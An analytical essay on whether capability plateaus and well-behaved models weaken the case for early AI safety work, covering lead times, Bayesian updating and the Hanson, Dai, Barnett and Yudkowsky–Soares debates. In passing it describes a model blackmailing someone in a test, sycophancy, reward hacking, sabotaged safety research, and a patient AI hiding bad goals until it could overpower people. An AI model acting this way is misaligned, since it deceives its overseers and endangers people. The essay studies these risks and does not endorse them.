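# Scaling Plateaus and Easy Alignment as Evidence Against Early AI Preparation

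## Early preparation and the evidence that could argue against it

Early preparation for dangerous artificial intelligence is work that people do before any AI system can cause a catastrophe. The catastrophes in question range up to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Part of the work is research, chiefly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Part of it is law, such as requirements to test models before release or to report accidents. The rest is the slower work of building institutions, from government testing bodies to the university groups that train their future staff.

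People who want this work to start now argue that some of it takes years, that a clear sign of danger may come late or never come in a form everybody accepts, and that a mistake with a system able to outwit its overseers may leave no chance to try again. People who would rather wait reply that nobody can design good safeguards for a machine nobody has seen, and that whoever faces the problem later will have more money and better tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

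Four observations often come up as possible reasons to relax. Capability gains might plateau despite continued investment. Gains might continue, but slowly and where everyone can see them. Alignment methods might keep working as models get stronger. And developers might find easy fixes for bad behaviour whenever it appears. Each of these bears on a different part of the argument for starting early, so it helps to separate those parts first.

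### Lead time and warning time

A preparation's lead time is how long it takes from start to working order. A danger's warning time is the interval between a clear sign of the danger and the danger itself. A preparation must start before the sign only if its lead time exceeds the warning time. For example, a country that needs six years to set up a competent testing body and will get two years' warning has to start four years before the sign. If it needed only eighteen months, it could wait for the sign and still be ready in time.

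Both sides of the debate use something like this rule, with different numbers. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of early work on AI risk, applied it to building a research field in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said the time it takes to build the field should roughly match the time until anyone needs it, and that being off by a factor of ten is "crazy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, argues for starting early in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years and people start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky says anyone who proposes to do nothing yet should have a schedule showing when each task will start and how many years it needs before the landing, and that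 without one they are just procrastinating. That seems fair, but someone who wants to start a task today should also be able to say how long it takes and why it can't go faster.

Lead times are long mostly when many steps have to happen in order. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many there are, and deep research may be similar. Ord says that he is least certain about this factor, and that the examples he knows from business run to a couple of years at most. So a claim that some piece of safety research needs a decade requires its own support.

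The warning time is even less certain, because it starts only when people agree that they have seen a sign. Yudkowsky compares the likely signs of advanced AI to smoke under a door, which is good evidence of fire but always open to dispute. He adds that experts misjudge their own fields. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. If a sign appears five years before the danger and people dispute it for four, they have one year left to prepare.

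Nobody knows in advance, either, when "four years before the sign" is. Hanson's interview includes a hypothetical case in which human-level AI appears all at once, on a date nobody can guess, with the average guess two centuries off. The chance of its arriving in any given year is then about one in 200, and Hanson grants that a half-percent chance for next year would be enough to justify doing something. He doubts the premise, because he expects progress to come in many small pieces, so that the arrival date would bunch around the average and people would see it coming. Ord told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038 but that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. With a range that wide, the same preparation could turn out to be years too early or months too late.

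A project with a long lead time can be worthwhile even if it might finish too late. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives the example of a book that, on his estimates, has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, which still leaves 80% of its expected value. A commenter on the essay would rather most people plan for AI to arrive early, partly because work aimed at a short timeline tends to stay useful if the timeline is longer, while the reverse is less true.

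The rule identifies only the work that *must* start early. Other work is worth starting early because its benefits grow. In his 2014 essay, Ord includes training people, gaining influence and recruiting helpers in this category, and he thinks an hour spent on recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. Narrow technical research, by contrast, can be worth much less when done early. Researchers may pick the wrong risk, the wrong approach to the right risk, or work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord finds it plausible that such early work is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

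### The factors of the case

The argument for starting now is a product of several quantities, and it helps to write them down:

- A is the chance that AI systems able to cause a catastrophe arrive within the period under discussion, say the next twenty years.
- F is the chance that ordinary methods then fail. Ordinary methods are whatever developers would do anyway to make a product behave, such as training on human ratings, testing, and patching what customers complain about.
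- S is the share of the resulting harm that only early work can avert.
- H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of acting now.

Early preparation is worth its cost when

A × F × S × H > C.

With invented numbers, if A is 50%, F is 20% and S is 10%, their product is 1%, so early work is worth paying for up to 1% of the harm. That is an enormous budget for a harm on the scale of a world war, but it would justify very little spending on something like a bad product recall.

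Under the lead-time rule, a preparation adds to S only if its lead time is longer than the warning time, because people could do faster work after the sign appears. This assumes they would in fact do it then, which may not be true.

C is easy to underrate. It includes money and years of skilled people's work, but also bad rules that are hard to repeal, benefits that arrive later, and the credibility that advocates lose if they raise an alarm too soon. Hanson worries especially about lost credibility, because a public that has learned to treat such fears as scaremongering may ignore them when the problem is acute.

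Each of the four observations acts on this product at a different place.

| Observation | What it would lower | How | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains stall despite continued investment | A | Dangerous systems come later, perhaps after the period ends | F: methods may be no better when progress resumes |
| Gains come slowly and in plain view | S | Warning time grows, so more preparations fit inside it | A over a long enough period, and F |
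| Alignment methods keep working in stronger models | F | Ordinary methods look likelier to hold in the next models too | A |
| Developers fix bad behaviour cheaply | F and S | Ordinary repair works, and its lead time is short | A, and any harm done before someone notices the fault |

Because the factors multiply, a large fall in any one of them is enough to defeat the case for early preparation. Someone can accept the most alarming estimates for three of the four factors and still reasonably hold back because of the fourth. But it is a mistake to treat the observations as independent. If capabilities stall, the models that people test for good behaviour are weaker than they would otherwise have been, and a weak model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what a strong one would do. The good news from a stall therefore partly overlaps with the good news from a run of well-behaved models.

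### How much an observation should move a belief

Alignment is "hard" if ordinary methods will fail on dangerous systems and "easy" if they will work. An observation rarely settles which is true, but it shifts the odds. The size of the shift depends on how probable the observation is if alignment is hard compared with how probable it is if alignment is easy.

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that current models would behave well with probability 0.9 if it is easy and 0.7 if it is hard. (0.7 is plausible because a hard problem may not have appeared yet.) Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 500 of each kind, models behave well in 450 of the easy worlds and 350 of the hard ones. Seeing good behaviour therefore lowers this person's belief that alignment is hard from 50% to 350/800, or about 44%. Models behave badly in the other 200 worlds, 150 of which are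 hard, so seeing bad behaviour would raise that belief to 75%.

The ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.7 to 0.9, is the likelihood ratio, and it determines how much the evidence changes the odds. Good behaviour multiplies the odds on "hard" by 7/9, and bad behaviour multiplies them by 3 (0.3 against 0.1), so one failure cancels slightly more than four successes. Four successes in a row, if each were an independent test, would lower the probability of "hard" from 50% to about 27%, and one failure after that would raise it to 52%. But successes are seldom independent. Four models from similar training, put through similar evaluations, may amount to little more than one observation.

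If both probabilities are 0.9, models behave well in 450 easy worlds and 450 hard ones, so seeing good behavior doesn't change the estimate. Much of the dispute about alignment evidence is over how likely models are to behave well in a hard world. Two people can start from the same 50%, look at the same well-behaved model and reach different conclusions, because one thinks trouble would probably have appeared by now in a hard world and the other thinks it would appear only in much stronger models, or only when a model could tell that nobody was testing it.

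### Good news has to balance bad news

The example has another property, which is easy to miss. Before looking, the person has an 80% chance of ending at 43.75% and a 20% chance of ending at 75%, and the average of those is 50%, exactly where they began. This is no accident of the numbers. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the general law, which in symbols, for a hypothesis H (nothing to do with the harm above) and a possible observation E, is

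P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If seeing E would raise the belief, failing to see E has to lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. Judges took an accused woman's fear as a sign of guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as one, since witches were thought to put on a bold front, so they could learn nothing from how she behaved.

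The same pattern is easy to find in arguments about AI. Someone who takes a model's deception as proof of danger, and its honesty as proof that it hides its deception well, is reasoning like Spee's court. They can still call honesty *weak* comfort, as in the 0.7 and 0.9 case, but they can't call it no comfort at all if they count deception as alarming. Likewise, if a stall in AI progress would reassure sceptics, continued progress has to worry them at least a little.

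In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained what this means for beliefs over time. He points out that a rational person can sometimes know in advance which way their beliefs will probably move, though people often think otherwise. For example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election knows that tomorrow's newspaper will almost certainly make them surer. But they can't expect their confidence to change *on average*, because the small, likely rise balances a large, unlikely fall.

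Carlsmith's AI example uses GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical future model. In it, a person thinks it 80% likely that the model will be "scary smart". They expect to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Many people in that position would say 10% or 20%, because the frightening model is still abstract to them, and then raise their estimate sharply when they encounter it. Carlsmith considers this an error and says he made a version of it himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together the two numbers implied that, once faced with such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than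 that, and he soon more than doubled the 5%.

It follows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that the probability they assign to a claim will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A sceptic who puts AI catastrophe at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

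Carlsmith also asks what sceptics expect to see. If they are right, most of their remaining uncertainty should resolve in their favour. He lists evidence that might resolve it this way, including another AI winter (a collapse of progress and funding, as happened in earlier decades), no signs of deception, and slow, well-coordinated progress. Three of the four observations are more or less on that list. A sceptic who privately expects to see none of this evidence should become less sceptical now.

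There are legitimate exceptions, one of which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. The passenger's chance of dying is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears, even though the passenger will probably survive. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is likely to arrive but likely to go well is in a similar position, and their worry should rise slightly each year that progress doesn't stall. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay gave the extreme case of a person who expects AI to stagnate but is certain of disaster if it doesn't. The same reader noted that worry can also fall predictably. If the risk is 1% in every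 year until 2050 and zero after that, each safe year lowers the total that remains. In the river example, though, the missing sign justifies a rise only to 10%. A passenger whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears has learned something else or had the wrong estimate before.

When the earlier estimate was simply wrong, which is the common case, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving straight to the better one. He is much more critical of a remark he overheard in 2018 from someone worried about AI, who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

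### A smaller risk and a weaker case

Suppose AI systems have behaved well, and the belief that alignment is hard has fallen from 50% to 44% as a result. If that belief is F in the formula, the whole product falls by about an eighth. Whether a preparation is still worthwhile depends on how far its benefits exceeded its costs before the news. A research programme that was worth ten times its cost is now worth about 8.8 times its cost and should continue. F would have to fall to 5% before the programme was no longer worth its cost, which would take about twelve independent observations of good behaviour in a row, each as strong as this one. But a burdensome regulation that was worth only 1.1 times its cost is now worth less than its cost. For the same reason, a person can consistently think catastrophe unlikely, say 2%, and still want many cheap preparations in place.

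The case for early preparation can also weaken while the danger stays the same. If better tools cut the time needed for some piece of safety research from six years to one, that research can probably wait for a warning sign, even though dangerous systems are as likely to arrive as before.

A higher estimate of risk can also fail to strengthen the case for reducing it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose, in the simplest model of this sort, that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount and carries the same risk of extinction, and that someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, survival becomes two percentage points more likely and brings on average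 five centuries' worth of value (this one and four more), for a gain of a tenth of a century. If the risk is 50%, survival becomes five points more likely but brings only two centuries' worth, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. The higher risk allows a larger reduction, but it shortens the expected future in the same proportion.

That result depends on the risk staying high century after century. If the danger is concentrated in the next few decades and then falls away, a high estimate for this century does raise the value of acting. A high estimate also raises that value for anyone who counts only people alive now, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth saves an average of five lives in every hundred, compared with two for a 20% risk.

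## The case for holding back

People who want to hold back on early preparation make two different arguments, one about timing and one about difficulty. Robin Hanson thinks trouble with AI will become visible while people can still deal with it, so work done long beforehand adds little. If he is right, S in the formula above, the share of the harm that only early work can avert, is small. Some AI researchers conclude from how developers have got their models to behave so far that ordinary methods will probably keep working, which would make F small. A person can accept either argument without the other, but both assume that AI improves gradually, so a sudden jump in capability would weaken both.

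### How people control powerful organisations

Hanson set out his position in 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. People worried about AI were then proposing kill switches, prior approval for an AI's actions, and designs that would make AI systems want to help humanity. Hanson began with firms, cities and nations, which are much more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter, yet stay mostly under control. None has destroyed the world, small organisations survive next to large ones, and outsiders can influence the large ones through elections, boards of directors and voting shares.

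Outsiders use law, competition, social norms and politics to keep organisations in check, without approving their actions in advance or knowing much about their motives. If a firm seems to harm people, outsiders can sue it or take their business elsewhere, bystanders can shun it, and political coalitions can shut it out. The firm's owners know this, and they would also lose their investment if they lost control, so they have good reason to manage the firm carefully, and everyone else can ignore most of what goes on inside.

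Hanson expects AI to give organisations new internal structures, and he thinks the people who introduce them should consider the risk of losing control. But he sees no reason for the rest of society to worry about this decades or centuries ahead, when nobody knows much about the architecture or motives of the systems. He asks why society shouldn't mostly wait and deal with the problems later.

Hanson grants that the usual methods sometimes fail, since wars, revolutions and theft happen. He also grants that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. Some people find that unacceptable and want today's humans to keep control over all their successors, biological or robotic. Hanson calls that problem very hard and not obviously worth solving.

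His 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* applies the same reasoning to particular cases. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do much more damage by ignoring its owners, but groups of humans already pose this risk through coups. Hanson doesn't see why he should worry more about someone losing their firm to an AI than to a group of humans. For accidents that hurt bystanders, such as car crashes, he thinks liability insurance is enough.

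The insurance point works for cars because the harm from each crash is small compared with what an insurer can pay. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and in the worst case nobody would be left to claim. The point therefore applies to AI only if a loss of control stays local. The comparison with organisations makes the same assumption, since a firm that goes bad is one among many and the rest of the world is strong enough to restrain it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a reply to a later post of his, objects to the comparison for a different reason. It grants that large organisations are in some sense superintelligent, but expects AI systems to be so much more intelligent that our modest success in managing groups of people is very little evidence about managing AI.

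### The exception for foom

Hanson makes one large exception to his advice, for a scenario he and Yudkowsky call "foom", in which one small AI project rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. The team finds a big improvement to its system's architecture, and the improved system helps it find several more. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else put together at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. Law, competition, norms and politics can't restrain something stronger than all the people who would apply them. Safety would then depend more on a good initial design, and Hanson accepts that if foom might happen soon, it could make sense for all of society to worry now.

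Hanson argues that the scenario requires a project that starts out tiny to pull ahead of everybody else, including rivals with similar systems. It isn't enough for machines to become much smarter than people, for this to happen soon, or for a world full of smart machines to grow much faster than ours. He thinks such a lead is unlikely because, although a single gadget may improve in jumps, the jumps average out across a field as wide as energy or transport, and "mental tasks" is a wider field still. In his 2022 post, he said he was puzzled that so many AI risk experts reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still treat the risk as a priority. He asked what makes early work on control especially valuable if progress isn't unusually lumpy.

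Even a fairly low probability of foom can justify spending most of today's money on it, though. Suppose people will eventually spend ten times as much on safety if AI arrives gradually, because they will see trouble coming, and that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when there is ten times as much money. A dollar spent today on preparing for foom then does as much expected good as a dollar spent on the gradual case once foom is about 9% likely, since 9% × 1 is roughly 91% × 1/10. At 20%, it does two and a half times as much. This calculation compares two kinds of early work and doesn't show that either is worth its cost. But it conflicts with Hanson's suggestion that people should give each scenario attention roughly in proportion to its probability, with some extra for extreme consequences.

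### What waiting buys

The reason to hurry is the possibility of foom, but in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gave two general reasons to wait. People will know more later, and resources saved now will grow. To illustrate the first, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have done nothing useful, because they knew nothing about the systems involved.

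The value of saving depends heavily on how long you wait. At a 5% annual return, a million dollars becomes about 130 million in a century, but only 1.6 million in ten years. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, so he found saving very attractive. Someone who expects it within ten years should find the argument weak, even if they agree with Hanson about everything else.

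He also distinguished between solving actual problems and thinking in general terms about problems that might appear. Most of the work in any field is solving actual problems, which is hard to do before there is a concrete system to examine. Even engineers who plan for disasters that never happen work from a design. They go through a nuclear plant's plans and ask what follows if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks, which they couldn't do with only a vague description of the plant. With cars, people could wait until they saw crashes, because each one was small and local and there were plenty to learn from.

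Hanson admits that some problems aren't like this. For example, countries sometimes do better to agree on a treaty before anyone builds a weapon. He thinks such cases are rare, and says the big question about AI is what fraction of its problems will be like that. That is a fair way to put the central question, but he doesn't explain how to estimate the fraction, and his skepticism rests mainly on how rare such problems have been elsewhere.

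### The signs he would act on

The interviewers asked Hanson what evidence would change his mind, and he gave fairly specific answers:

- **Large gains from a single innovation.** As an AI researcher he had noticed that papers gave the credit to a system's architecture, when most good systems were good because somebody had done a lot of work on the details. He suggested experiments that vary the architecture and the effort separately. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, one team can't suddenly leave the others behind. If it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could.
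- **A big architectural difference between human and other primate brains.** Hanson accepts the standard account in which humans pulled ahead because modest improvements let them accumulate culture. A major difference in brain design would make him think that intelligence can come in large lumps.
- **A break in the data on job automation.** He had been studying about 800 categories of American jobs, which raters had scored for automation on a five-point scale over twenty years. About 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation, and that had hardly changed. When jobs became more or less automated, employment and wages barely moved. A departure from these patterns would be news.
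- **Experts who judge that the remaining problems are few.** Long-serving researchers could keep a list of what AI still can't do, and raise the alarm when the list got short.

These signs would arrive at very different times. Experiments on architecture could give an early indication that foom is possible. The job data would probably change late, because firms have to adopt a technology before it affects their staff, and Hanson said it tracks the actual impact of AI rather than the extreme possibilities. People could use it to judge when to prepare for trouble in the labour market. Hanson gave no numbers for how short the list of unsolved problems must be, or how far the job data must depart from trend, so people could see the signs appear and still disagree about whether it was time to prepare.

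Impressive demonstrations are not among the signs. Hanson said that every AI boom since the 1930s produced demonstrations that impressed people at the time, and that experienced researchers could list the simplifications behind each one. He thought AlphaGo, which beat a top Go player in 2016, was a jump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

Hanson largely kept to this position after ChatGPT appeared. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he extrapolated from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth and predicted that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will start to double every few months or faster within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He expected the transition to take roughly a decade, which he thought would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. He also compared planning for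 AI control now with planning in 1500 to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that this comparison leaves out what matters most, since nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from something more intelligent than themselves that might kill them all if they failed to control it.

### Grounds for urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied to the 2017 post that there are reasons to hurry even if no single project ever outgrows the world. Hanson points out that older generations lose power but still retire comfortably on their savings. One of Dai's reasons is that he doubts property rights would protect humans in the same way from AI systems far more capable than they are, whether there is one such system or a million.

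Another concerns competition, which Hanson counts as a safeguard. Giving an AI system the right values and preventing them from drifting adds a constraint to its design, which probably makes the system more expensive to build and run. If developers release human-level systems without this constraint, aligned systems may never become competitive. Dai also thinks AI systems could take over the economy at a pace that seems slow to them and fast to us. Systems much smarter than humans might manipulate people's beliefs and values so well that people would need an equally capable aligned AI to protect them.

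Dai challenged Hanson most directly on timing. If both sides agree that the problem will eventually be worth working on, when to start depends on how hard it is, which warning sign leaves enough time, how much better the tools will get, and how well today's resources convert into later ones. Someone who weighs these factors differently from Hanson could reasonably conclude that the sign has already passed. Dai cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who didn't consider foom very likely but still thought alignment urgent. Christiano guessed at the time that human labour had a 15% chance of being obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called those numbers wildly extreme and was happy to bet against them.

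He also discounted such people because researchers in most fields say their own field needs more money, so outsiders should want better evidence than a specialist's call for funds. Dai answered that Christiano could probably earn more in other work and was paying for other people's alignment research himself.

They also disagreed about saving. A funder can invest money and spend it later, but a researcher who stays out of the field this year doesn't add a researcher in twenty years. If skilled people are scarcer than money, as Dai believed, money saved for later will buy little. Hanson thought that progress on problems mostly depends on the total resources people put in, rather than the time they take, and that AI control didn't look like an exception. This conflicts with Ord's point about serial depth. Dai was partly concerned with philosophical questions about values, which he thought could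 take a century to resolve even if work started immediately. Hanson doubted that the answers would be much use, and expected most of the useful work to come once people could see what form the systems took.

### Slow adoption

Hanson's default scenario assumes that AI abilities won't increase faster than customers can usefully apply them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton also focus on adoption. Their website, AI as Normal Technology, presents AI as transformative, but not as superintelligence. According to the summary in Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, they think even true AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities) would take decades to spread fully through the economy, because it would face the same barriers as any other technology that businesses adopt. It would still transform some industries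 and displace some workers.

Slow adoption is a reason to wait even if a company makes a sudden leap in the laboratory, because the rest of the world would still take years to trust the new system with anything important. People would find its faults in customer service before they put it in charge of a power grid. If adoption takes thirty years, there is ample time for most preparations.

Slow adoption also favours resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, over safeguards against one predicted failure. A hospital with paper records and staff who can work without computers is better off whether the fault comes from an AI system, a hacker or a burst pipe. It can improve these arrangements after each incident without a correct theory of AI. Such preparation is unlikely to be wasted, even if Hanson's analogy with the year 1000 holds.

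But slow adoption protects only against harms that depend on institutions adopting AI. If an AI system could break into computers on its own, or help an attacker design a weapon, it could cause harm before hospitals and banks adopted it. Evidence of such capabilities should therefore count against relying on slow adoption, even while economic statistics show little change. So should rapid adoption, over months rather than decades, in places where mistakes have serious consequences.

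### Safety through successive versions

The other argument for holding back starts from the record of existing models. In November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their company, Mechanize, in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The essay opens with the remark that critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI is safe to build. Hanson's caution about specialists who ask for money applies just as well to specialists who would lose money if others became alarmed.

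Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution can only act on the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and nothing that the brain learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter directly, much as human learning changes the connections in a brain. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, who will very probably come to think so too. On this comparison, training mostly produces what the trainers intend.

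The essay's argument from iteration is less theoretical. People made cars, planes and electricity safe by releasing successive versions, watching what went wrong and adjusting. The essay claims that AI has followed the same course, and that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable and better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

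Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it fits a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. They also argue that the book's theory is unfalsifiable. Even if they are right about the motives, that is only limited reassurance, because humans with ordinary motives have started wars, and a very capable system that was vindictive in a human way could still be a serious danger.

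The GPT series is evidence for a low F, but it is weaker than it looks because the models were becoming more capable at the same time. A model that barely understands an instruction can't follow it, so some of the improvement in obedience is just improvement in comprehension. That improvement doesn't show that a model which understands its instructions will do as its developers intend. The relevant evidence is the record of cases where developers found that a model understood but misbehaved, and then fixed it.

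Iteration also works only if people can see each failure and each failure is small enough for society to survive. Car failures met both conditions, though a great many people died. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long intermediate range, where they are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and where people can observe failures and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be a usable range of this kind, and much of the dispute over iteration is about whether they are right.

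### Whether current effort is enough

Someone who believes alignment is manageable may still want much more work on it, or may think enough people are already doing it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who previously worked at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, holds the second view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He is an unusual source for this view because his former career gave him an interest in the opposite conclusion.

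His central reason is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any one new model to give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because training is so expensive, models improve only slowly during training, and progress between models has been very smooth. In his blog post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says he is "fairly convinced" that alignment will happen by default, and describes current models as nice and somewhat naive. He relies partly on experiments about deception, and partly on the fact that the reasoning that models write out before they answer contains no plan to take over the world.

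For stronger systems he proposes a chain. Developers use an aligned model to help supervise the next one, which is only slightly smarter, and then use that one to supervise its successor. Garriga-Alonso described the idea in a reply to Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic. He then named the beliefs that would damage his view if they turned out to be false:

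- People can keep checking each new model with less and less effort, and the models' values don't drift further from the original with each step.
- Perceived intelligence keeps rising at a fairly steady rate, with perhaps one or two larger jumps but no continuous acceleration.
- A model that seems aligned won't produce false safety research unless its reasoning gives it away.

These commitments are unusually clear, and the first is more demanding than it sounds. If each step in the chain preserves good values with probability 99%, twenty steps succeed about 82% of the time, but at 95% that falls to about 36%. A researcher who watched three or four steps succeed couldn't easily tell which probability applied. The third belief is also difficult to check, because successful sabotage looks just like ordinary research that came out wrong. Hubinger agreed that current models are quite well aligned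 and that the present level of investment is working, but he expects the problem to get substantially harder. He also said that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

Other researchers have become more optimistic without concluding that safety work can level off. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That is roughly a sevenfold drop, so a safety programme worth ten times its cost on his old estimate would be worth about 1.4 times its cost on the new one.

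Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he says they are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet, and that the problem hasn't been solved just because it can be. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the size of the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. If he is right, models have behaved well so far partly because of safety work, and their record can't show how they would behave without that work. Garriga-Alonso seems to accept this, as he gives Anthropic's researchers much of the credit for the good record and says things would be terrible if everyone stopped.

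### What they would still do

None of these people argues for doing no safety work. Barnett and colleagues find sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended) concerning, and consider them the most plausible future risks because both already occur. Their argument from iteration also requires developers to keep looking for faults and correcting them. They don't say how much of this work there should be, or whether developers would do enough without outside pressure.

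Garriga-Alonso wants people to do "all the obvious things for alignment" and watch for signs of trouble. He approves of research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so that they can study the fault. He thinks everyone else should move to neglected problems, such as the welfare of digital minds, preventing one person from gaining permanent power, defending against bioterrorism, and the risk that economic incentives destroy what people value. Much of this is itself preparation for advanced AI, so his advice would redirect early work more than reduce it.

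Hanson told AI Impacts that some people should always work on AI risk. A dozen could be enough to judge whether it's time to start, and a hundred would probably be enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong. He had no objection to work on hackers, deepfakes and other problems that people already face. But it bothered him that a much larger number of people who thought about the future, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had settled on this one scenario. He suggested a book with twenty chapters, each on a different future, one of them about AI risk.

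He also thought it might already be time to set up the tracking system, so that everyone else would know when to begin. Such a system takes time to establish because the people who run it need enough experience to judge how close AI is to solving each kind of problem. They also need to earn other people's trust before they issue a warning, or people will argue about it instead of acting on it.

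## The case that good behaviour today says little

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement that a record of well-behaved models provides very little evidence. Their pessimism is older than most of that record. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) recalls that on 1 April 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". This was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the institute's stated reason was that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment. ChatGPT came out eight months later. Since Yudkowsky didn't reach his view by watching chatbots, their good behaviour doesn't remove his original reasons for it, though it could still be evidence that those reasons were wrong.

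### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could win a conflict with humanity from the time after. Until that point, no AI can kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. Once an AI could do either, it must never try, because it would succeed. Developers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

Developers can train thousands of models and learn from each. But they can't learn how a model behaves when it could overpower humans, because if it behaved badly then, nobody would be left to correct it.

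Good behaviour from an AI that can't yet win a fight with people is weak evidence that it has good goals. Fighting would gain it nothing, so it would cooperate whether or not it wants what we want. S.K., a user of the discussion site LessWrong who wrote a passage-by-passage reply to Barnett and colleagues, points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that destroyed mankind today would gain nothing. This argument applies only to an AI that can judge its chances. One with bad goals and poor judgement would attack too early, or steal something and get caught. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence against crude bad motives, but hardly any against patient ones.

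The danger could also begin without anyone noticing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the essay by Barnett and colleagues, thinks this is one of the book's better points and concludes that people should stop well before the most likely point of no return.

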